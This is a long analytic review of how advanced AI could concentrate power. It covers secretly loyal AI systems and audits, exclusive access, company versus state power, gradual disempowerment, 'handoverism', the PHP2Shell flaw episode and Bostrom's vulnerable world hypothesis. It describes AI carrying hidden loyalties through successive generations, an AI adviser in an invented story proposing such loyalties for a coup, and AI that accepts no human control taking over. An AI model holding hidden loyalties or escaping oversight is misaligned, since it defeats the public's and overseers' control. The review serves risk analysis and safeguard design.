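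They expect this protection to weaken once AI does most AI research. Fewer employees would then watch the process, and the systems doing the work might already obey the chief executive. Each generation of AI would help design the next, so a hidden loyalty could pass down to systems that an army buys, and careful checks at the time of purchase might come too late.

The paper proposes countering this danger with audits by outsiders who have access to a model's inner workings and training data, although how well such audits can find hidden goals is a separate question. It also recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of the work, and that security rules apply to the most senior executives. Finally, it recommends that armies buy from several independent suppliers so that one compromised developer can't corrupt every system.

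These measures work only if someone outside the company is competent to check it. If one developer is far ahead, its auditors will have weaker AI than it does, and armies may find no other supplier good enough. The danger of secret loyalties therefore depends heavily on how many developers stay close to the leader.

### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group could also gain power from AI that no one else is allowed to use. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow between organisations and inside them. Rising costs may drive some developers out of the market, a government may merge the rest into one national project, and faster AI research may turn a short lead into a long one. Davidson gives a 40% chance that four months of fully automated AI research would bring as much progress as three earlier years. Inside the leading organisation, managers may restrict a dangerous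 model for good safety reasons, while the chief executive or the head of state demands an exemption. Once AI can replace the researchers, the organisation no longer needs to give them access to its best models.

Even without robot soldiers, the people who keep access to advanced AI would have better political advice, legal analysis and propaganda than everyone else. A head of state could use them to win elections and find gaps in the constitution. A company could use its AI to build a vast industrial base, then switch it to making weapons if the government tried to break the company up.

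In response, Davidson and colleagues propose making some AI capabilities public and limiting others to particular groups. They argue that general strategic advice should usually be public, so that opponents can work out what a leader is really planning. Auditors and ordinary employees should have access to AI research tools. Several government bodies should oversee weapons work, and those who defend important systems should get hacking tools before anyone else. Companies should disclose what their internal models can do, even if they never release them. Disclosure would help legislators and competitors recognise a dangerous lead, but they would still need some way to act on it.

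### How the three dangers combine

The report includes a short story in which the American government puts a man called Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his work. His AI adviser, which only he may use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside body is advanced enough to find the hidden loyalty. The army deploys the systems, and when the president moves towards war, Reeves uses them to take power.

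Each danger in the story makes the next one easier to bring about. Openly loyal researchers can give other systems a secret loyalty, and exclusive access keeps outsiders from discovering it. Reeves does not want to rule at first, and he thinks he is preventing a disaster when he acts, so screening candidates for obvious ambition might not have helped. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely such events are, but it illustrates why Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI development into one project unless other dangers require it. They accept that a merger could slow a race between companies and make theft harder. If a government goes ahead with one, they want legislative committees, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee the project.

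A leader who wants power could try to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues answer that no government can change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would defend measures that protect them. They also expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would try to seize power only if an easy chance came up. This is a good argument for safeguards against someone like Reeves, but it is less reassuring about a president who is already replacing judges and election officials, because they are the people who would defend the rules.

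### How likely is it, and who would do it?

Davidson and colleagues mostly discuss control of one country. In the LessWrong post introducing their report, they suggest that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to first seize the country leading in AI, currently the United States.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article published in Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that both conditions hold would put the total chance of such control at about 14%, plus the risk from cases where either condition fails.

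The two largest routes both involve a head of government. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few checks at home, so the main obstacle is the strength of other countries. In the other, the head of a democratic government allies with a leading AI company. Each solves the other's biggest problem, since the politician can stop the state from restraining the company and the company can supply AI that obeys the politician. Courts, the legislature, competing companies and the partners' own staff would still stand in their way, as long as these groups kept enough power to act.

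Routes led only by the head of a company add up to about 8%. nonplus rates them lower mainly because a company would first have to overcome its own country's government, which can notice the company's growing power and block it. If the routes don't overlap, about 15 percentage points remain for all other routes. More than half of the total involves a head of government, so those routes must account for roughly 12 to 15 points.

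The ranges around these figures are wide. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep judgments consistent, but it adds no new evidence. Past coups offer little help, because the argument is that AI would remove the conditions that made coups rare in stable democracies. The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the total, since nonplus gives a reason for it that others can examine.

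The limit of 25 people also affects which scenarios count. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has between ten and twenty members, so it would qualify if it kept its power permanently. A ruling class of a few thousand owners would not, though everyone else might notice little difference. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future America where a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear and believe, without having to overthrow the government. The country still holds elections, which go to whoever offers voters the best material benefits. People accept this because they are getting rich.

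### Could a company overpower a government?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra is more worried about companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), she begins by observing that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, a society may need AI to find software flaws before attackers do, catch fraud and protect people from intelligent drones. This works while several developers offer AI of similar quality. In mid-2026, the leading companies were within a few months of each other.

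Cotra argues that the same lead of a few months could matter much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. The leading company might soon have systems far stronger than anyone else's. Police and armed forces would then depend on that company, because only its own AI could adequately defend against its systems. If those systems were loyal to the company's chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be relying on "foreign double agents". The company might instead keep its best AI for itself and develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

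Cotra and nonplus do not flatly contradict each other, because Cotra gives no probability and says the danger depends on how suddenly AI research speeds up. Also, nonplus counts only cases in which fewer than 25 people end up in permanent control. A company that held frightening power over a government for several years and then lost it, or shared it with too many people, would not count. If a president depended on one company and the two struck a deal, nonplus would count the result as a partnership between a head of government and a company, so the 8% understates how often companies matter.

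They do differ over whether the state can still act when it needs to. nonplus assumes that the government will see the danger and have the means to stop it. In Cotra's scenario, the government may not see the danger, because the company keeps its best model private, or may no longer be able to stop it, because its own defences run on the company's systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI that companies use internally, describes how governments could lose this ability by accident, as they come to rely on a company's AI for critical strategic work. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the state acts before it becomes dependent. Until then it has the advantage over any company, but afterwards it may need the company's permission to act.

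Davidson and colleagues point out that antitrust cases often take years, that American law permits a monopoly if it doesn't behave anti-competitively, and that a chief executive can hide a company's strength behind subsidiaries. If AI research sped up as much as Cotra fears, a court case that began on the first day would end far too late. But a government that feared losing its army could instead send police to a data centre or take over the company. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that nationalisation would give the executive branch great influence over what the best AI systems are trained to value. Linch found this worrying too.

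The choice between Cotra's reasoning and nonplus's lower figure for companies depends mainly on how far one developer could pull ahead. Cotra's reasoning is strongest if one developer pulls far ahead within months and few outsiders know it. If the lead grows more slowly, or there are several suppliers, nonplus's figure seems more reasonable.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would need to verify that companies follow each rule. The sales rule would stop a firm from building a secret lead, but it conflicts with the advice of Davidson and colleagues to keep the most dangerous military and hacking abilities away from the public. A narrower version could require the company to give such models to several public bodies and competing developers. Cotra also considers keeping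 several companies evenly matched, but notes that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe.

### Would human rulers be worse than machines?

In a rough research note, Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson questions whether human control, even by a tyrant, would be better than control by machines, as many people who worry about AI assume. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, and they still benefit from both when they can get away with it. Developers try to reward AI only for helpful and honest behaviour, and they can watch its conduct more closely than any society watches its members. Davidson finds current AI systems kinder and more patient than most people, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

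A random human or AI is the wrong comparison, though, because we need to know about those that would seize power. Future AI may have better values on average but vary much more, and its worst cases may be very bad. Suppose moral quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that only those who score below a threshold *t* would seize power. Their average score is

μ − σ × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*t* − μ)/σ,

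and φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and the area to its left. To take invented numbers, let humans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let AI have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. With a threshold of −2, the humans who seize power average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −2.9. AI is better on average in this example, but the AI that takes over is worse.

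Davidson draws a similar graph and then explains why it may mislead. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate values than on their respect for law and for other people's choices. Training might make an AI care about human welfare but fail to make it accept human control, and such an AI could take over and then treat people fairly well. Humans who want absolute power may be unusually self-obsessed or callous. Some enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which seem less likely motives for an AI. Davidson adds that a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, but could avoid them by taking AI advice.

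Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but he also gives reasons for doubt. A ruler whose position was secure would have less need to harm anyone. Future AI may spend most of its training on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and a civilisation run on the resulting drives could be almost worthless by human standards.

LessWrong readers debated this claim in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that trial-and-error training often gives AI different goals from those its developers wanted, and that the goals of advanced systems may make no sense to people. That reader also thought AI far more likely than humans to cause extinction, since almost no competent human wants everyone dead. Another replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a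 dictator with perfect AI servants might replace nearly the whole population. The first reader answered that most human desires, even the desire to be feared, involve other humans. People who survive under a tyrant may also see conditions improve, which extinction would rule out.

The point about survival is the best reply to Davidson because it doesn't require the tyrant to be kind. It is weaker if AI can keep a regime in power forever. Past tyrannies often ended when the ruler died or the ruler's allies changed sides, but permanently loyal AI could prevent such defections and make the ruler's death matter much less. On present evidence, a hostile AI seems more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction but less likely to be deliberately cruel. Which is worse overall depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad one considers it, and neither Davidson nor the critics can estimate this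 with much confidence.

The two kinds of takeover may also be hard to tell apart. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports the objection that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI seeking power, and would look blurry at the time. Davidson and colleagues say that plotters might stage a coup using AI they wrongly believe to be loyal, then rule for a while until the AI removes them.

### The state as barrier and as vehicle

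On MIRI's argument, laws would have little effect once superintelligence exists, because a misaligned system would ignore them. Laws matter much more in a human takeover. If AI obeys people, the rules about who may give it orders could decide whether the same robots defend a parliament or dissolve it. This is the best support so far for the claim that institutions decide the outcome.

But the claim can't simply mean that governments should have more control over AI, because the state is both the main barrier to a company that wants to rule and the main vehicle for a politician who does. Suppose, with invented figures, that nationalising AI companies cut nonplus's 8% for company-led routes to 2%, but raised the routes through a head of government from 12% to 18%. The total would not change. Surveillance poses the same problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that it could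 help uncover a group plotting a coup, but the official who runs it may belong to that group.

It matters which part of the state gains power, because an oversight office that answers only to the president does not restrain the president. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to inform legislators from all major parties, as well as the executive. In an interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar likewise favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A court or parliament that has to evaluate an AI-written legal argument in a week will need help from comparable AI.

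Companies can also restrain governments by refusing to supply AI for some purposes. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as an early warning of the dangers of concentrated power. A company's right to refuse could block a president's illegal order, but it would also let an unelected executive overrule a lawful one. Davidson and colleagues want contracts that let either the government or the company veto particularly dangerous projects. These vetoes protect the public only while the two sides remain independent, so they would fail if a president and a chief executive agreed to rule together.

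Domestic law also does little to constrain a foreign autocrat. Safeguards that slow AI development in a democracy could make it easier for an autocracy to overtake that democracy, and a single national project meant to prevent this could give one domestic leader exclusive access to the AI it develops. Treaties might reduce the pressure on both sides to race, but an autocrat who expects to win has less reason to sign one.

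Constitutions have worked partly because rulers needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refused. Once machines carry out the orders, a legal limit on a ruler has force only if someone has built it into the machines' training and chain of command. Legislatures and courts would have to do this while they can still rely on human soldiers and officials to enforce their decisions.

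## The case that people lose power without anyone seizing it

People could also lose power without a coup or a machine rebellion, if governments and companies gradually stopped needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. It argues that this could happen even if AI improves steadily, without an intelligence explosion, and even if every AI system does what its users ask. Progress on alignment would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

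### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two things that keep governments and markets working for people. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these institutions depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

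In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. People spend the money they earn from work on what they want, so companies have to supply those things to get it. The state's need for its citizens has had similar effects. The historian Charles Tilly argued that rulers built more responsive institutions because they relied on citizens for money and soldiers. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing armies had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies did this, and in South Korea and Taiwan it helped bring about democracy two generations later.

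States funded by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, show what can happen when a state depends less on its citizens. They don't need to tax their citizens much, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Citizens who pay little tax also tend to take less part in politics.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nothing from its people.

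### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a democracy gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and wage earners' spending, and 20% from taxes on company profits. Over twenty years, AI takes over most paid work and the two shares reverse. Nobody has broken a law, and the government may have more money than before.

Tax revenue from wages falls just as more people need benefits. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho expects the government to "strike a deal" with the AI companies at this point, in which they pay more tax in return for influence over how the state spends it. Carvalho adds that countries without large AI companies may have nobody to strike a deal with, because a foreign company can shift its profits to a tax haven.

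The government now has less incentive to fund education, which used to raise future tax revenue but has become mainly a cost. A general strike would hardly affect the budget. Citizens once had some economic leverage over the government, but now most of them live on state payments, which gives the government leverage over them. If they protest, AI surveillance may help the police stop them early. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition AI and that these purchases reduced the unrest.

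People could lose power even while elections continue. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards might still meet, but need other AI systems to explain the decisions they are reviewing. Kulveit and colleagues think that voters, and even politicians, could eventually have little influence over the decisions made in their name.

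The weak point in this argument is the step from incentives to behaviour. Retired people pay less tax than workers and often live on state pensions, yet politicians court them because they vote. If votes are enough on their own to influence politicians, a population living on AI profits could protect itself in the same way. Defenders of the dependence argument would answer that retired people live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, and that governments respect elections partly because ignoring them would cause more trouble than they could handle. No country has yet tested whether votes still protect people when the state doesn't need workers or soldiers, so history doesn't settle which explanation is right.

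### How people lose influence over the economy and culture

Companies would replace people for ordinary commercial reasons. A business whose managers check every AI decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power. Employers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for human workers, and few similar rules apply to AI. Replacement can begin before AI does a job well, because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over.

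The early stages may be pleasant. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. This suggests that people may have little reason to complain until late in the process, although the model isn't a forecast.

People could then lose power in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, they are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever, but their share of spending and decisions shrinks, and most economic activity serves purposes that nobody chose. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might be nearly free while food and housing become unaffordable. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, thinks there is an additional 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control in a way that ends in extinction,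 through causes such as pollution, resource depletion or war. This is his personal estimate, and Kulveit and colleagues don't give one.

Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideas have often spread, but a movement that ruined everyone who joined it would eventually run out of members. Once AI systems can write, pass on and respond to ideas, an idea could spread without benefiting people or even involving many of them. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

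Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress such behaviour, so people still controlled how the models behaved. The case for a loss of cultural influence is more speculative than the economic one. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it with more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might likewise flourish while having little effect on how civilisation develops.

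### Why one loss speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state cannot be relied on to correct the economy, or voters to correct the state, because influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape law and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same with much larger profits, and companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. Favourable laws and opinions would then help them grow further.

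Fixing one loss of power can also cause another. If the state redistributes AI profits, people keep an income but depend on the state for it. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state would reduce that danger, but it would also give more power to the people or AI systems that shape voters' opinions.

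Kulveit and colleagues describe these side effects without estimating their size, which would depend a good deal on how the laws are written. A minister can threaten to cancel a monthly payment, but it is harder to take away shares in AI companies that citizens own outright, or a payment that the constitution guarantees. Competition between countries is a more difficult problem, since a country that accepts slower growth to keep people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. For this reason Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role, such as compulsory human oversight or a ban on AI owning assets, mostly as ways to gain time. They say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

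### Carvalho's version, in which an elite wins

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the rich and powerful may lose control along with everyone else, while Carvalho worries about a future in which they keep it. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and says it would come from short-sighted adaptation rather than a plot. Three mechanisms, which he calls amplifiers, would make AI's political effects much larger than those of earlier automation.

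Economic concentration is the first factor that amplifies this loss of power. Western governments fear falling behind China and need growth to pay for pensions and health care, so they exempt AI companies from planning, energy and data rules, finance them and protect them from spies. With cheap capital, these companies buy power stations, chipmakers and the businesses they supply. A business that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI can't easily go back, so its supplier can raise prices and take much of its profit. The supplier could also cut off a company or a whole country, with an effect like a strike by all its knowledge workers.

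All this requires the leading companies to stay ahead. Carvalho became less sure they would after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model in January 2025. If AI becomes cheap everywhere, he expects the winners to be people who already have capital and connections, or companies that build popular products on top of the models.

The second amplifier, the breaking of democratic and egalitarian institutions, works even without such a lead. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. If machines did the work, elites would have no material reason to support schools, public health care or a basic income. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays tax on the profits, and employs cooks and gardeners, who also pay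 tax. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its house, it would need no customers and no staff, whereas even a feudal lord needed a steward and a blacksmith. There would then be no sales or wages to tax.

This example makes escape look too easy. Robots need minerals, chips and energy, which few families could produce for themselves, and a state can tax land or buildings even when nobody sells anything. But Carvalho argues that the people with influence over the state might not want it to do so.

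The third amplifier is a collapse in human productivity. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of the participants in coding competitions, while its predecessor had done about as well as the median participant. A student who reads this may decide not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the program might beat 95% of the next generation without getting any better. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Zhou (2026) recalls writing that Zhou's own artistic skills would always remain minimal, partly because of AI. Carvalho expects three other mechanisms to add to the decline: practising one skill helps people learn others, people pick up skills from those around them, and children in a neighbourhood without work have fewer examples of working life to follow.

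Carvalho also presents evidence against a collapse in human skill. AI has made people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development. After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals studied its moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. People may keep improving at a skill they value for itself but give up one they learned only for a wage. The collapse is the least well supported of the three amplifiers, but the dependence argument doesn't need it, because AI could make workers unnecessary even if they were as skilled as ever.

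### Why today's owners could lose too

Some people hope that humanity could live on its investments, much as a landlord lives on rent. The English landed aristocracy was in a similar position before the industrial revolution. It owned most of the country's capital, which was mainly land, and dominated politics. Within one or two centuries it lost most of its power to people who built factories and railways.

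Part of the reason was that land stopped being the most valuable kind of capital. Owners could have invested in everything new, but the fastest growth often came from businesses that didn't yet exist or didn't need their money. Even today, nobody can buy a share of every start-up. Newcomers therefore keep part of the gains, and those gains compound. If original owners lose a fraction *ℓ* of their share of the economy in each round of investment, and newcomers keep what they gain, the owners' share after *n* rounds is

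(1 − *ℓ*)ⁿ.

If the owners lose 1% of their remaining share each round, they hold half of the economy after about 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, they hold less than half after seven. They could still be getting richer. If the economy doubled in each of those seven rounds, it would be 128 times as large and their wealth 61 times as large. Owners might not notice this relative disempowerment for a long time.

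The aristocrats lost to other people, though, so their history shows that present owners may be replaced, not that humans as a whole will be. For humans to lose out, AI systems would have to own wealth or control the wealth that people nominally own. The law can forbid AI systems from owning wealth, but it is harder for people to keep control of their own. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do. They would know even less if the managers were AI systems working faster than anyone could follow, so people could legally own everything but decide very little.

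### Choosing to let AI govern

By late 2026, some people in the AI industry were discussing whether to give up control on purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an engineer at a large AI company who expected an AI to end up ruling people, and considered this much better than everyone dying. Supporters of a deliberate transfer hope for more than survival. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Critics call this position "handoverism".

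There is a serious argument for letting AI govern without human control. Human governments start wars and tolerate poverty, and an AI with good values might do neither. An AI that answered to nobody would also be useless to a would-be dictator, whereas obedient systems make coups easier.

Teslo objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) describes her concern that a permanent transfer of power would take the choice away from later generations. This is the strongest objection, because even a fair referendum wouldn't answer it. Voters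 can normally remove a bad government, but a vote for a permanent AI ruler would also bind everyone born afterwards.

There is no good measure of how many people support the idea. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate of 30–40% of the AI safety community and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. In November 2026, Axios reported that executives at competing companies were attacking a view common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the accusation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements, while Williams points to more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders.

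Executives' beliefs may matter less than whether they have an alternative to handing control to AI. Mowshowitz argues that they don't, and that the only better plan is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using aligned AI systems to monitor and contain the others. But this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak knows of no good way to set one. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observes that organisations which bet on AI have done best, and that whatever their original goals, they tend to give more and more of themselves to it. This is an insider's view of the competitive pressure that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. A country could vote against handing control to AI in a referendum and still do it through thousands of smaller decisions to delegate tasks.

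### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that people are only onlookers in such scenarios. He finds that all of the many feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* make matters worse, and that none represents people who notice what is happening, get angry and organise. He considers this close to technological determinism.

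Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. Today's opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand protective rules. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and may absorb job losses more easily, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a single worldwide loss of power is unlikely.

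Jedlička's main proposal is that expectation alone could cause a rupture. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people believe that a technological singularity is near, their response could change the course of AI before any such threshold exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". The term covers only reactions strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't count. A prediction of the singularity could frighten people into preventing it. The concept is hard to test in advance because observers can tell only afterwards whether a reaction was strong enough. Jedlička also says that the timing and form of a social singularity are difficult to predict.

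Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they make the good point that AI could help a government predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. They also don't claim that the outcome is inevitable. The Luddites may even support their case, since the army suppressed them and the machines stayed. Workers won much more later, through unions and the vote, when factories couldn't run without their labor. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before a sudden uprising.

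The disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance has the best chance while employers and governments still need people, but if wages rise before they collapse, few people will have lost much while that is still true. Waiting for widespread hardship could mean waiting until strikes no longer work. Jedlička's idea is that fear of the future can mobilise people who are still doing well, though he judges current protests too small to stop the spread of AI.

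## The case that criminals and other small groups gain dangerous power

AI could spread the ability to do damage to more people than any police force can watch, whereas coups and machine takeovers concentrate power. This worry contains three claims: criminals may use AI to do more of what they already do, a small group may use it to cause mass destruction, and a criminal group may come to rule. Each depends on different conditions, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

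| Claim | Skill needed | Compute needed | State weakness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals do more of what they already do | Little, because AI supplies some of the expertise | A subscription or a few rented chips | Slow policing and out-of-date software |
| A small group causes mass destruction | Practical expertise, unless AI can replace it | Little, if a capable model is available | One missed plot |
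| A criminal group comes to rule | The ability to fight, tax and administer | Enough to compete with governments | An army and police that collapse or change sides |

### Ordinary crime and the PHP flaws

Fraud, extortion and computer break-ins take skilled work, and AI makes skilled work cheaper. Criminals don't need superintelligence, or even a better model than their victims have. The first claim is therefore the easiest to accept. But if banks, police forces and software makers use AI as well as criminals do, crime may change without growing much.

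A race of this kind took place in October 2026 over PHP, a free programming language used by about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how it began. In 2024 a developer noticed signs of a serious flaw while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix had drawbacks. The small security team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on other people's servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day.

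The foundation and large hosting companies then prepared in secret for ten weeks. Two days before the planned release, identification numbers for this flaw and a related one began to circulate online. The PHP project published its fixes the next day, 21 October. Some attackers were already active, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. These attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

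The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries by 26 October. The confirmed successes were 35 break-ins to decoy servers, which a researcher had configured to favour the attackers. No organisation had publicly reported a successful attack. One security company had blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the statement because it could not confirm the link.

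Whittaker credits the early distribution of fixes and also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The danger continued into November, when Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that PHP had repaired seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security profession had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the alarm also made people install the fixes.

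*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with this, since Calif's report came 67 days before the first known attack. This is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but weaker evidence about criminals, because a count of attempts doesn't measure damage or show how much the attackers relied on AI.

The case also shows how much can depend on a small institution. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, paid for the audit that led to the first discovery. The PHP Foundation calls the later delay "a structural failure" and blames it on a lack of resources and the way the security team made decisions. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

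### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In March 1995, members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says they wanted to bring about the end of the world. The cult was willing to kill on a vast scale but lacked the means to do it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if the means of mass destruction became easy to get. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made one from common household materials, a ban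 on research would only have delayed the spread of the secret, and many cities would have been destroyed.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

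In one version of this scenario, small groups become dangerous because a technology is both destructive and easy to use. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, but a single success would be catastrophic if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act and that no punishment could deter them.

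Persuading people not to attack would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of six powers of ten, measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the number of willing people lowers the largest requirement they could meet by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% of the range. If the range covers three powers of ten, the figure is 10%.

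Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require states to detect and stop almost anyone who began preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. In some cases, states would have to build it before the dangerous technology was invented, so people would have to accept it without having seen the threat.

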